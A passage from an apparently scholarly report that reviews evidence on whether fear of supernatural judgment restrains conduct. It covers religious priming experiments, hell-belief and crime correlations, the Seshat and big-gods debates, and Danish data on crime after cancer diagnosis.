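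Their second experiment, with 75 people, is more informative about why religious words increase giving. Religious words again raised giving, from $2.56 to $4.56, but words about civic institutions, such as *jury* and *police*, raised it to $4.44 without referring to punishment after death. If both kinds of reminder work equally well, the religious one may simply make people think of rules, or of somebody enforcing them, rather than of hell.

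Many similar experiments followed. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Shariff and three colleagues pooled 93 of them, with 11,653 participants. In the 25 experiments that measured how people treated others, religious reminders improved behaviour by about 0.27 standard deviations. The effect appeared among religious people but not reliably among others, as one would expect if it depended on belief.

An average effect of 0.27 is small enough to make the early successes look suspicious. An experiment with 25 people in each group would detect a true effect of that size only about one time in six, and a researcher would need about 215 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. When most published experiments are small and most of them succeed, there are probably unsuccessful ones that nobody published. Michiel van Elk and colleagues reanalysed the pooled data in 2015 using two methods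 of correcting for this. With the first, they checked whether smaller experiments reported larger effects and estimated what a very large experiment would have found, which left no effect. The second, a Bayesian correction, left some effect. They concluded that no reanalysis of the old experiments could settle the question and that it would take large, preregistered new ones.

Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough had by then run a preregistered replication of the dictator game experiment, which did not reproduce the original result. Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough (2018), in *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers*, tried again online, where players could be almost certain of their anonymity, and in one experiment let players take money from the stranger. The scrambled sentences made no difference, even to religious players. Openly reminding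 players of religion had a small effect on the religious ones, but the effect did not depend on whether they saw God as punishing. This last result matters most here, because fear of punishment ought to be strongest in people who believe in a punishing God.

Even when a religious prime works, the result is hard to interpret. McKay and Whitehouse (2014), in *Religion and Morality*, treat the evidence as tentative and point out that a religious word might prompt moral behaviour directly, without any thought of a god. They also note that the same word may remind one person of a compassionate God and another of a punitive one. *The Influence of Divine Rewards and Punishments on Religious Prosociality* describes an experiment in which reminders of God made people take more risks when the risks had no moral side, and fewer when they involved doing something immoral. The people who took more risks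 were presumably thinking of God's protection.

Experiments can also remind people explicitly of punishment, which gets closer to the question. Townsend and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, did this in dictator games with the Ik, whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull had earlier made notorious for selfishness. People gave significantly more than the control group only when they were both reminded of supernatural punishment and told that the recipient was needy. This doesn't show that the threat of punishment added anything, which would require comparing the two groups told of a needy recipient, one with the reminder and one without. The sample was also small and consisted of whoever was available.

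Priming people with hidden religious words is therefore not a dependable way to study fear of judgment. Open reminders may have some effect on believers, but researchers would need large samples to measure it and would have to specify which punishment they meant and when it was supposed to happen. A preregistered experiment that randomly assigned religious people to reminders of either hell or misfortune in this life would be simple enough to run.

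### Hell, heaven and crime

*Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates* (Shariff and Rhemtulla, 2012) cites earlier experiments in which students who believed in an angry, punitive God tended to cheat least on an academic task, while those who believed in a comforting, forgiving God cheated more. In this report's terms, a forgiving God raises *r*, the chance of remission, and so lowers the expected penalty.

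Shariff and Rhemtulla compared surveys of 143,197 people in 67 countries with national crime rates. Crime was lower where more people believed in hell and higher where more people believed in heaven. Both associations remained after they accounted for national income, inequality and other differences between countries.

Most people who believe in hell also believe in heaven, so the two rates tend to rise and fall together, and the analysis estimates the association between each belief and crime while holding the other constant. For example, if 80 per cent of people in two countries believe in heaven, but 75 per cent also believe in hell in one country and only 50 per cent in the other, the second would tend to have more crime. The share of people who expect a reward but no punishment predicts crime, which fits the deterrence account rather well. But the estimates are fragile because they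 depend on the fairly few countries where the two rates diverge.

This correlation does not establish that belief in hell deters criminals. The data describe countries, and a country could have many believers in hell and little crime without the believers being any more law-abiding than their neighbours. Young men commit a large share of crime everywhere, but national surveys of belief also include women and older people. Official crime figures also depend on whether victims trust the police enough to report what happened. A country with efficient police may record more theft than one where victims see little point in reporting it. If efficient police forces are more common in countries where people have stopped believing in hell, that alone would produce part of the correlation.

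Bourrat and Viciana (2016), in *Supernatural Beliefs and the Evolution of Cooperation*, raise two general objections to correlations of this kind. The first is that neighbouring societies copy each other's religions and laws, so 67 countries provide far fewer than 67 independent tests. This is known as Galton's problem, and controlling for world region only partly solves it. The second objection is to surveys that ask people about their morals. Atkinson and Bourrat (2011) had found, among 355,298 respondents in 87 countries, that people who believed in heaven, hell or a personal God condemned various misdeeds more strongly. But people can condemn things they do themselves, and religious people seem particularly inclined to give answers that make them look good.

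Shariff and Rhemtulla's study avoids this last problem, because crime figures don't depend on what believers say about themselves. But its results contrast with those of the surveys. In the surveys, people who believe in heaven tend to hold stricter opinions, while in Shariff and Rhemtulla's study, countries where more people believe in heaven tend to have more crime, once belief in hell is held constant. Hope of heaven may make people strict in opinion and lax in conduct, but it seems at least as likely that one of the two results comes from the way the researchers had to measure things.

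### Putting money on the end of the world

All of this assumes that people who say they believe in judgment expect it to happen. They might say so because their family does, or because it is the respectable answer. The restraint condition depends on *p*, the credence that guides a person's choices, which survey answers may measure poorly. Economists can normally measure credences by offering bets, but no one can verify the outcome of a bet about judgment after death.

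Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, announced that on 21 May 2011 God would take the saved up to heaven, and that everybody else would suffer on earth for five months until God destroyed the world. For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues waited outside his Bible study meetings on 8 and 15 May and offered people a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks. If Camping was right, money would be useless to everyone by then. For comparison, they recruited Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect judgment but say that nobody can know the date.

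Each person marked which amounts, up to $500, they would accept in four weeks instead of $5 now. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count, and if it did, drew an amount at random. If the person had marked that amount, they got a post-dated cheque for it. Otherwise, they got a $5 cheque they could cash at once. Since the marks could not affect which amount was drawn, nobody gained by misstating their preferences.

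The 29 Adventists needed a median of $7 to wait. Of the 23 followers of Camping, 22 turned down every amount below $500, and the other wanted $200. Suppose that both groups are equally impatient and weigh gambles by their average outcome. A follower who is just willing to swap $5 now for an amount *V* later, with *δ* as the discount for waiting, must then believe in the prophecy with a probability of

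$$b = 1 - \frac{5}{\delta V}$$

The Adventists' median gives *δ* = 5/7, and with *V* at 500 the result is 98.6 per cent. These people were not just repeating what their friends said.

There are reasons not to take the figure too literally. Some followers may have been less certain but seen the question as a test of faith. Someone who thought there was a 60 per cent chance of facing God the next Saturday might well have avoided a choice that showed they were planning for June. Religious belief would still have governed their choice about money, but through fear of how the choice would look to God. The stakes were also modest. For someone who did not believe Camping, insisting on $5 meant giving up about $37 on average if the choice had a 50 per cent chance of counting, and about $5 if it had a 6 per cent chance. Followers chose in much the same way in both conditions, although with 23 people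 only a large difference would have shown up.

The people outside Camping's meetings, who came on a Sunday afternoon to hear the date of the apocalypse explained, were also more committed than is typical of people who say in surveys that they believe in hell. The strictest may still have stayed away from the experiment, since about half of those approached in the two groups declined after reading the consent form, some because taking part seemed like gambling or work on the Sabbath. The experiment shows that a professed belief in judgment can be sincere enough to control what people do with money. It doesn't show how many ordinary believers hold theirs that firmly, or whether a judgment at some unknown date influences anyone as much as one expected next week.

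The study also did not measure honesty. Camping's followers were closer than almost any other healthy people to the situation this report examines, because they expected ordinary life to end within a fortnight and judgment to come with it. Giving them the die and the two cups, with winnings paid immediately, could have shown whether people cheat when they expect both.

### Punishment after death, or only a god who watches?

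The beliefs in these studies differ in whether they would give a reason for restraint to somebody with no time left.

| Evidence | Belief | Behaviour | Bearing on punishment after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-cultural games (Purzycki and colleagues; Lang and colleagues) | The god knows what people do, and punishes | Dividing coins fairly | Mixed with punishment in life |
| Open lists (Bendixen and colleagues) | What angers the god | Dividing coins fairly | None, since people did not list when punishment comes |
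| Word priming (Billingsley and colleagues and earlier work) | Religion in general | Giving to a stranger | None |
| National crime (Shariff and Rhemtulla) | Hell and heaven | Recorded crime | Direct, but only for countries |
| Camping's followers (Augenblick and colleagues) | Judgment on a known date | Taking money now or later | Shows sincere belief, with no test of honesty |

Of these results, only the one about hell and crime directly links a penalty after death to wrongdoing, and it is among the weakest as evidence of cause. The die games are much better evidence about behaviour, but they can't show whether a farmer is afraid of hell or of drought.

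Belief in an afterlife can also change behaviour without fear of punishment. *Belief in an Afterlife Influences Altruistic Helping Intentions* reports a survey of 300 people in Iran, in which those with stronger belief in an afterlife were more confident that they would risk their lives to save someone else, especially close relatives and the young. A person who expects to survive death may simply have less to lose by dying. These were stated intentions, and people who say they would risk their lives for a relative may still behave badly in other ways, such as cheating a business partner.

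The belief that a god knows what one is doing was the more consistent predictor of fairness in the games. If players were fair because they would have been ashamed to cheat in front of that god, the same belief could restrain a dying person who expects no judgment after death. But we can't tell from the games whether players were moved by shame or by fear of misfortune.

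## Did belief in punishing gods help large societies to form?

If fear of a god makes people a little fairer to strangers, as the die games suggest, the effect could add up over centuries. A town can trade, collect taxes and raise an army more easily if its people mostly keep their bargains. Several teams have therefore searched the historical record to see whether societies grew larger after they began to believe in punishing gods.

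### Which gods, and how belief in them spread

Ara Norenzayan set out the big gods hypothesis most fully in his 2013 book *Big Gods*. Foragers in a small band know each other, so a cheat soon loses his reputation, but people in a city deal mostly with strangers. Norenzayan argues that groups whose gods helped strangers to trust each other grew, beat their rivals and won converts, and that belief in these gods spread with them. This is cultural group selection, in which a belief spreads because the groups that hold it do better, even if it puts individual believers at a disadvantage. According to *Are Big Gods a big deal in the emergence of big groups?* (Atkinson, Latham and Watts, 2014), Norenzayan thinks this process may have begun as early as 10,000 years ago, as nomadic bands gave way to farming societies.

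Dominic Johnson, who co-wrote *The Good of Wrath*, starts his explanation earlier, with smaller groups. In an interview with the online magazine This View of Life, he describes looking for a way belief benefited individual hunter-gatherers in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. Their groups had no police, but they had language, so one witness to a theft could tell everybody. A man who feared the spirits would steal less and so give his neighbours fewer reasons to punish him. On this account, natural selection favoured the habits of mind behind that fear because of this benefit to the believer. Johnson accepts that competition between groups helped such beliefs spread once societies grew.

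The two also disagree about which supernatural agents matter. Johnson counts ancestors, ghosts, witches and impersonal forces such as karma, as well as gods. In *Big Gods, small wonder*, a commentary on Norenzayan's book, he points out that he and Norenzayan read the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's study of 18 hunter-gatherer societies in opposite ways. Norenzayan stresses that in 11 of the societies the gods do not prohibit murder. Johnson replies that in the other seven the gods do, and that all 18 had supernatural sanctions of some kind.

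Johnson also objects to Norenzayan's emphasis on watching. Security cameras deter criminals because they help the police to catch them, and he argues that a god who only watches would deter nobody. (Norenzayan agrees that fear of punishment does most of the work.)

### The trouble with counting societies

Early tests compared how common such gods were in different kinds of societies. In 1960 the sociologist Guy Swanson found that, among 39 societies, those with more layers of government were more likely to believe in a high god, an all-powerful creator. Later researchers found similar patterns in larger samples. Johnson tested 19 predictions linking moralizing high gods to cooperation, using a standard sample of 186 pre-industrial societies.

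Atkinson and colleagues argue that Galton's problem undermines almost all this work, because neighbouring societies copy each other's gods, so they are not independent cases. Only four of Johnson's 19 results hold after adjusting for world region, and only two after also adjusting for the influence of Christianity, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism. Most of the moralizing high gods in the sample belong to societies that Christianity or Islam had reached. Coders found only eight such gods outside the major world religions. One was the god of the ancient Hebrews, the only one of the eight societies larger than a petty chiefdom. Missionaries may have introduced several of the other seven gods.

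Along with a punishing god, Christianity and Islam brought scripture, missionaries and a claim to be true for everyone, and they often arrived with traders or armies. A correlation between belief in punishing gods and large societies can't separate the effect of the belief from the effects of these other things. It also can't show whether the belief or the large society came first.

### Ninety-six cultures on a family tree

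In 2015 Joseph Watts and colleagues published a test designed to deal with both problems. They studied 96 Austronesian cultures, whose ancestors spread from Taiwan as far as Madagascar and Easter Island. Linguists have built a family tree of the Austronesian languages, and the researchers used it as a rough family tree of the peoples. They placed each culture's traits at the tips of the tree and estimated how often those traits had appeared or disappeared along the branches. If ten related islands share a god because their common ancestors worshipped it, the researchers can count this as one change instead of ten.

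A culture may have a moralizing high god, a complex political system, both or neither, and the model estimates how fast cultures move between these four states. If moralizing high gods help complex political systems to form, cultures that have them should become politically complex at a higher rate than cultures that lack them. Watts, Sheehan and colleagues (2015) report no support for this prediction in *Pulotu*, a paper describing the database used in the test. Instead, cultures that were already complex gained moralizing high gods at a higher rate than simpler ones.

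The team then tested a broader category that included punishment by ancestors, local spirits and forces like karma. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Yirka's (2015) *Research shows belief in supernatural punishment, rather than 'big gods' of religion*, belief in this broader kind of punishment drives political complexity, while belief in moralizing high gods follows it. This fits Johnson's account better than Norenzayan's.

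The result for moralizing high gods rests on few cases, though. Only six of the 96 cultures had such gods, while 37 had broad supernatural punishment and 22 had high political complexity, according to Nautilus' *Which Comes First, Big Cities or Big Gods?* (2015). Norenzayan told the magazine that the results were broadly consistent with his view, since he regards local punishing spirits as precursors of big gods. He also warned against generalising from one region.

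The choice of cultures makes that warning more serious. The database leaves out peoples whom a world religion had strongly influenced before anyone recorded their traditional beliefs in detail, so it omits Java and Bali, where Islam and Hinduism had taken hold. This makes sense for studying traditional religion, but Norenzayan's hypothesis is largely about how world religions spread.

Borrowing is another difficulty, because a language tree traces what cultures inherit, but a chief can also adopt a god from the people he trades with. *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion* reports that high gods fitted its family tree worst of all the traits it examined, which would be expected if societies gain and lose them easily. It also cites an earlier study that found high gods changed fairly slowly in Austronesian and Bantu societies, so the problem may be smaller here. Watts and his co-authors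 themselves suggest that moralizing high gods spread through exchange between complex societies.

Archaeological evidence independently supports the political half of the reconstruction. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* describes earlier work that used the Austronesian tree to infer that an ancestral Pacific people had no government above the local community, and archaeologists have found only small settlements from that period. Beliefs about which offences anger the ancestors are much harder to confirm by excavation.

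### The Seshat letter and its missing data

Seshat is a databank in which researchers record the features of past societies century by century. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used it for a letter in *Nature* that claimed to settle whether moralizing gods or large societies came first worldwide. LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions* says the letter covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years. The letter reported that moralizing gods appeared only after societies had reached about a million people. In the 12 regions with enough data to compare, social complexity rose faster in the seven centuries before these gods first appeared than in the seven centuries after.

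*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the letter's basis for classing societies as lacking such gods. In 490 of the 801 observations (61 per cent), the presence of moralizing gods was recorded as unknown or suspected unknown. The analysis had counted all 490 as absences, which the letter did not mention.

Suppose a valley acquires writing in its fourth century on record, and its first texts mention a god who punishes theft. Its complexity scores run from 0 to 1, as Seshat's do.

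| Century | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Moralizing god | unknown | unknown | unknown | present | present | present |

If we treat unknown as absent, belief in the god begins in century 4. Complexity rose by 0.35 in the two centuries before that (from 0.15 to 0.50) and by 0.10 in the two centuries after, so the growth seems to have come first. But if people already feared this god in century 3 and couldn't write it down, complexity rose by 0.10 in the two centuries before the belief began and by 0.35 in the two centuries after. Dating the belief one century earlier reverses the conclusion, and the table doesn't show which date is right.

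The same thing happened with the real data. When Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance back by a century, the smallest unit in the analysis, the large rises in complexity came after the gods instead of before them. Seshat almost never records moralizing gods in a society before it had writing or literate visitors. In Hawaii, they are first recorded when Europeans arrived, although historical reconstructions suggest that Hawaiians already believed in spirits who punished wrongdoing.

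Conquest made the problem worse. In three Asian regions, the recorded population jumped from a few thousand to between 18 and 22 million within a century because coders gave the region the population of the empire that had conquered it. Belief in the conquerors' well-documented gods arrived at the same time. Beheim and colleagues repeated the test without the six regions where gods came with conquest or missionaries, and found no clear difference between growth before and after the gods appeared. When they dated the gods' appearance 300 years earlier in the remaining regions, the growth again came after it.

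A missing record is sometimes good evidence that a belief was absent. If a careful observer spends years describing a people's religion and never mentions a god who punishes theft, the people probably didn't believe in one. But if nobody could write, we would have no record whether or not people feared such a god, so the missing record isn't evidence either way. The letter treated both cases alike.

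The critique shows that the million-person threshold was unfounded, but it can hardly establish its own conclusion that moralizing gods came first. Beheim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between an observation being unknown and being counted as an absence. This implies that the dataset contained only about a dozen known absences, against roughly 300 known presences. If we drop the unknowns, we have to estimate when moralizing gods appeared with only those dozen or so absences for comparison.

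### After the retraction

Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted the letter in response. They then expanded the database, revised how they handled missing data and adopted a more direct statistical test of causes. In *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues (2022) maintain their main finding that the largest increases in social complexity came before big gods, and conclude that big gods did not contribute to those increases.

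In *Big Gods and big science*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) argue that large societies and moralizing religions often occur together because intense warfare and productive farming drove both. This also conflicts with Johnson's hypothesis, since Seshat's definition of moralizing supernatural punishment includes impersonal forces and weak or partial beliefs. The Austronesian study found that belief in supernatural punishment, broadly defined, helped to produce political complexity, while Turchin and colleagues find that it was probably a consequence of changes driven by farming and war. The two studies cover different regions and use different measures and methods, and it isn't obvious which to trust.

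Defenders of the big gods hypothesis did not accept the new analysis. Norenzayan and Benjamin Purzycki had both signed the 2021 critique, and Purzycki later challenged the corrected data with other colleagues. They objected that the "inferred absent" codes had no basis in the historical record, and used a simulation to argue that the team's method could not identify causes. Turchin and colleagues replied that the critics had overlooked more than 400 pages of published narratives and tables justifying the codes, and that the simulation relied on unrealistic assumptions about how the data arose.

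Publishing the reasons is better than entering zeros without explanation, because other historians can now check them. But some of the inferences cover very large gaps in the evidence. Seshat Databank's *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward Reviewed Data Tables* infer that people in Latium, the region around Rome, believed in supernatural punishment during life from 3600 BCE. The tables base this on oaths calling down the gods' anger, which appear in the earliest writings of most neighbouring cultures, and on similar formulas shared by related languages. This is a reasonable guess, but 3600 BCE is about three thousand years before the early Roman laws that the tables cite.

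The hypothesis has also changed during the dispute. Turchin and colleagues note that in early versions moralizing gods drove the first rise of complex societies, while in later ones they are one of several things that helped such societies consolidate and keep growing. The later version is more plausible but harder to test. If shared fear of a god kept an empire from falling apart, for example, the empire might have survived two centuries longer without growing any faster.

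The claim that big gods came first and made the earliest large societies possible now looks doubtful, since neither the Austronesian study nor the corrected Seshat analysis supports it. Whether lesser punishing spirits helped is a more open question, and the best evidence that they did comes from one family of cultures.

### Hell and bad harvests in the databases

These debates concern supernatural punishment in general, much of which would not threaten a dying person. The Austronesian study sorted beliefs by who punishes, and Yirka gives crop failures and locusts as examples of what people feared.

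The Seshat Databank now records punishment after death separately from punishment during life, and its online database has 455 entries on the afterlife. Seshat codes punishment after death as present in the Wukari Federation in nineteenth-century Nigeria, citing an ethnographer's account that evildoers might escape punishment in life but would certainly receive it in the underworld. It codes such punishment as absent in the kingdom of Dahomey, and as unknown in several Wolof kingdoms of Senegal because little documentation of their religion survives.

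Researchers could use these entries to test whether societies grew after people began to fear judgment after death, but missing data would probably be an even bigger problem than before. In Seshat's entries for Latium, punishment after death is coded as unknown until 264 BCE, while punishment during life is inferred for more than three millennia before that. People swearing public oaths name the disasters that will befall them if they lie, and the wording of these oaths can survive for a long time. Private fears about the underworld leave fewer traces, with exceptions such as the Egyptian tomb warnings. An analysis that ignored this difference would therefore tend to date belief in punishment after death too late.

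We can infer little about any particular person from even a correct entry. Seshat codes punishment after death as present in Latium from 264 BCE, and a main source is the poet Lucretius, who lived about two centuries later. He complained that priests and poets had frightened people with the idea of endless punishment, and he thought the fear was nonsense. The entry covers both Lucretius and the people he was trying to reassure, who might have behaved quite differently from him on their deathbeds.

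How people behave when they know they are dying also contributes very little to a society's success. If everyone had two weeks' warning of death, those weeks would be about a thousandth of a forty-year adult life. A belief that kept merchants honest for decades but had no effect once they knew they were dying could still help a city to grow. Conversely, fear of hell might stop a dying man from cheating his business partner even if Turchin and colleagues are right that moralizing religion never helped to build a state.

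## Do people behave worse when they expect to die soon?

Fear of judgment can restrain dying people only if some of them would otherwise behave worse. In theory some would, because someone with little time left has less to fear from angry customers, employers or courts. But they may be too ill to cheat anyone, or have little use for the proceeds. The evidence comes mainly from laboratory games, which have a definite last round but don't involve dying people, and from a Danish study of crime after a cancer diagnosis.

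### Last rounds in the laboratory

Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Online Appendix for Beliefs in Repeated Games*, review two experiments that isolate the effect of a known ending. Both used the same prisoner's dilemma. In one, every game lasted ten rounds. In the other, each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, so games lasted ten rounds on average but nobody knew when they would stop. Experienced players cooperated about equally often in the first round of both. Cooperation then fell almost to zero by the last round of the fixed-length games but did not decline in the others.

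Players learn to defect near the end of games of known length. When the payoffs favour cooperation, experienced players cooperate more than beginners in the first round and less in the last. In the version most favourable to cooperation, it usually breaks down about one round earlier for every ten games played. Because people die only once, beginners, who defect less in the last round, are probably the better guide to behaviour at the end of life.

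Some last-round defection may also come from mistrust. In experiments where people pay into a common fund, they give more when they expect others to give more, and in at least one of these experiments both contributions and expectations fell towards the end. Aoyagi and colleagues asked players how likely the other player was to cooperate, and in eight-round games they expected little cooperation in the last round. Both players in such a game finish together and then go home, whereas a dying person's relatives go on living with each other. A man who cheats his dying sister still has to face the rest of the family, so she has less reason than a laboratory player to expect cheating and to cheat first.

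### Crime after cancer in Denmark

*Breaking bad* (2026), by the economists Steffen Andersen, Elin Colmsjö, Gianpaolo Parise and Kim Peijnenburg, uses Danish registers to link hospital diagnoses to criminal records. It followed 368,317 people diagnosed with cancer between 1980 and 2018, according to the American Economic Association's *The hidden social costs of cancer* (2026). After diagnosis, their chance of committing a crime in a given year rose by an average of 0.10 percentage points, a 14 per cent increase on the usual rate of 0.69 per cent. The study counted only crimes that led to a conviction.

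The economists compared cancer patients with people who would get cancer later. People who never get cancer would make a poor comparison group, because a bad neighbourhood, for example, can make a person more likely both to fall ill and to break the law. Suppose one woman is diagnosed in 1995 and another of the same age in 2001. Until 2001, the second woman's behaviour gives some idea of what the first would have done without cancer. The analysis also allows for each person's usual tendency to offend and for changes with age and calendar year. It is valid only if the timing of a diagnosis is close to random, which seems reasonable because the two groups' crime rates did not diverge in the years before diagnosis.

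Crime fell at first after diagnosis. A working paper by Andersen, Parise and Peijnenburg (2021), also called *Breaking Bad*, covers slightly fewer people and puts the average rise at 0.087 points. It reports that the crime rate was 0.14 points below normal in the year of diagnosis, rose above its old level two years later, and was 0.13 points above normal after five years and 0.20 after ten. Peijnenburg told Moul (2026), in *The "Breaking Bad" Effect*, that patients have to be in relatively better health before they can commit crimes. Sick pay and savings may also delay the need for money.

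The effect is small in absolute terms. In a typical year after diagnosis, about 8 patients in 1,000 commit a crime that leads to a conviction, instead of about 7. ScienceAlert gives shoplifting and drug possession as typical offences. Some of the drug cases could be patients using cannabis for pain or nausea, which would be illegal but not dishonest.

Andersen and colleagues found no relationship between having had cancer and how long an offender avoided arrest, which suggests that convictions didn't rise because illness makes criminals easier to catch. Criminal charges rose by about the same proportion as convictions, so the rise probably wasn't due to judges treating patients differently either.

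### Lost income or a shorter future?

The economists propose two main reasons for the rise. Cancer reduces what people can earn legally, which makes stealing more attractive. In the restraint condition, this raises *g*, the gain from the wrong, because money matters more to someone who has lost income. Cancer also shortens people's expected lives, so they expect to suffer less from punishment, which lowers the earthly penalty in the condition. Only this second reason is a final-period problem.

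To see how the second could work, suppose that a conviction would cost someone a fixed amount in each of the next five years, perhaps in lost wages. If she survives each year with probability *s*, the number of years in which she expects to pay is

$$s + s^2 + s^3 + s^4 + s^5$$

If she has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each year, she can expect to serve about 4.9 years for the conviction. If cancer cuts that chance to 80 per cent, she can expect to serve about 2.7 years, or 45 per cent less. A penalty she expects after death would not shrink in this way.

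There is good evidence that money is part of the reason cancer patients commit more crime. Denmark pays for cancer treatment, so patients don't need to steal to cover hospital bills. (Moul contrasts this with James Verone, an uninsured American who robbed a bank of one dollar in 2011 because he hoped to get medical care in prison.) But patients' employment fell by 1.5 percentage points in the year of diagnosis, according to ScienceAlert. In the working paper, crime rose by 0.098 points among patients whose income fell and by only 0.017 among the others, too little to distinguish from no change. Homeowners' crime rates did not change significantly.

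Crime among patients' healthy partners also rose, by 0.049 points. Their own life expectancy had not changed, so a shorter future cannot explain the rise. The couple's loss of income or the strain of caring for someone with cancer might explain it.

A 2007 reform provides a stronger test. Denmark merged 271 municipalities into 98, and because municipalities administer sickness and disability benefits, some patients came under a less generous authority without moving. The economists called a municipality stingy if it replaced less of cancer patients' lost income than the median municipality did. For people whose area became stingy, a diagnosis raised crime by 0.093 points on top of the 0.072 estimated for everyone else. The merger presumably did not change their chances of survival, so this extra crime must have come from the loss of support. The extra crime also makes it less likely that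 patients had simply become worse at avoiding arrest, since a benefit cut would hardly affect that.

To test the effect of a shorter life expectancy, Andersen and colleagues estimated how much each diagnosis reduced a patient's chance of living another five years. They compared patients whose chances fell by more than the median with the rest. In the long run, only the patients with the larger drop committed more crime. Deadlier cancers also tend to reduce income more, so they repeated the analysis with controls for income.

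One reason to doubt that the patients were responding to their prognosis is that the economists predicted survival partly from marital status. They also found elsewhere that the rise in crime came from single patients. If single people are less likely to survive, the group with the poor prognosis contains more of them, and its higher crime rate may partly reflect living alone without anyone else's wages to rely on.

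The timing of the rise in crime after a cancer diagnosis also fits a slow loss of work and benefits better than an expectation of early death. The effect grew for about five years and then stayed high. If patients committed crimes because they did not expect to live long enough to suffer the consequences, the effect should have been strongest once they had recovered from treatment and then faded as their prospects improved. Someone who has lived for eight years after a serious cancer usually has a better outlook than on the day of the diagnosis.

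The kinds of crime committed are harder to explain by lost income alone. The table uses the working paper's figures. Violent offences come from a separate classification, so they overlap with the other rows.

| Offence | Average yearly rate (%) | Rise after diagnosis (percentage points) | Rise relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crime | 0.684 | 0.087 | 13% |
| Economic, such as theft and drug dealing | 0.410 | 0.053 | 13% |
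| Non-economic, such as vandalism | 0.053 | 0.016 | 30% |
| Violent | 0.095 | 0.015 | 16% |

Most of the additional crimes were economic, but so are most crimes. Non-economic crimes rose more relative to their usual rate, though they are rare and the estimate is imprecise. A patient who smashes a bus shelter gains no income from it. He might do it because he no longer fears prison, or because he is angry, drunk or in pain.

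The economists looked for signs that cancer makes people more willing to take risks and found none. Speeding tickets did not become more common, and in experiments with real money the patients seemed, if anything, more cautious. But only 38 people in the cancer sample had taken part in those experiments, far too few to rule out a change.

### Few of these people were dying

By the time the Danish patients' crime rate rose, many of them were no longer close to death. When Andersen and colleagues restricted the analysis to people who survived for at least six years, the estimated rise was 0.098 points, about the same as in the full sample but less certain. So the effect does not depend on people in their last months. In the year of diagnosis, crime fell further among patients with the worse prognosis.

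This doesn't show that dying people are especially honest, because courts do not convict the dead, and a man who forges a cheque two weeks before he dies will probably never be charged. The registers are therefore least informative about the period when earthly punishment no longer deters. They also omit most of the wrongs that a dying person could still commit from bed, such as lying about a debt or setting one child against another.

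The study covers people aged 18 to 62, with an average age of 48. It leaves out older people because they could retire, so a loss of earnings would affect them differently. Many people who die of cancer are older than 62, and the result may not apply to them. It also may not apply in places where illness brings larger medical bills or less public support, although the economists expect the effect to be stronger there.

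### Growing old without turning to crime

Old age also shortens the future, though more gradually than a diagnosis does, yet adolescents and young adults commit most crime. If a short future were enough to make people dishonest, crime should become more common with age. Older people's share has grown. In the United States, people over 35 made up 21 per cent of arrestees in 1985 and 41 per cent in 2019, according to the working paper. But they were still a minority, even though the group includes everyone from early middle age onwards.

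The comparison is crude. A man of 75 may steal less than a man of 20 because he is weaker, richer or less impulsive, or because he no longer has friends who steal. Having less time left could still make him more inclined to steal, but not enough to outweigh these differences. Crime is also a poor measure of ordinary fairness, because a pensioner with a clean record may still cheat at cards or hide a defect in a car he is selling. But the pattern counts against the idea that people generally become dishonest as they near death. In the Danish study, patients above and below the median age responded to cancer in similar ways.

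### Comparing believers and unbelievers after diagnosis

The Danish results do not bear directly on fear of judgment, because we don't know which patients believed in it. The variables that Andersen and colleagues list for their 2021 sample include income, education, marriage, home ownership and physiotherapy fees, but not religion. The published *Appendix of “Breaking Bad”* (2025) also omits religion from the characteristics on which it compares people close to diagnosis with people ten years away from it. Membership of Denmark's national church would be a poor measure of belief in judgment, since many members don't believe in hell.

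To test whether belief restrains people more when death seems nearer, researchers would need to compare how much believers' and unbelievers' behaviour changes after diagnosis. Suppose that in an ordinary year 8 in 1,000 unbelievers and 6 in 1,000 believers commit a crime. If the figures after diagnosis are 9 and 7, believers are still more law-abiding, but their belief has not restrained them any more than usual. If the figures are 9 and 6, it may have. Researchers would also need to record belief before the diagnosis, because illness can change what people believe.

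Researchers would also have to ask about belief in judgment after death separately from churchgoing and belief in a god who is watching now. A congregation may bring meals, lend money and visit the sick, which could prevent crime by making up for lost income. A useful control group would therefore be patients who attend church as often as the believers in judgment but don't expect to be judged. The difference between the two groups should be largest among patients with the worst prognosis, because earthly penalties deter them least.

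Expecting to die soon could strengthen or weaken the restraint that belief in judgment places on conduct, and the effect might differ between religions. Someone who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year gives a penalty thirty years away about a fifth of its full weight, and a penalty two years away about nine tenths. A diagnosis that shortens the wait from thirty years to two therefore makes judgment count about four times as much. But the same diagnosis can also make pardon seem easier to arrange, as the arithmetic of deathbed repentance showed.

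Crime may be too rare for a comparison of believers and unbelievers to work. The working paper's average estimate has a standard error (roughly, the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.019 points, even with almost 4.9 million yearly observations. Suppose half the patients believed in judgment, researchers knew which half, and crime varied equally within each half. The difference between the believers' rise in crime and the unbelievers' would have to be about 0.11 points, more than the entire average rise, for researchers to have a four in five chance of detecting it. A survey of a few thousand patients would have almost no chance of detecting a difference.

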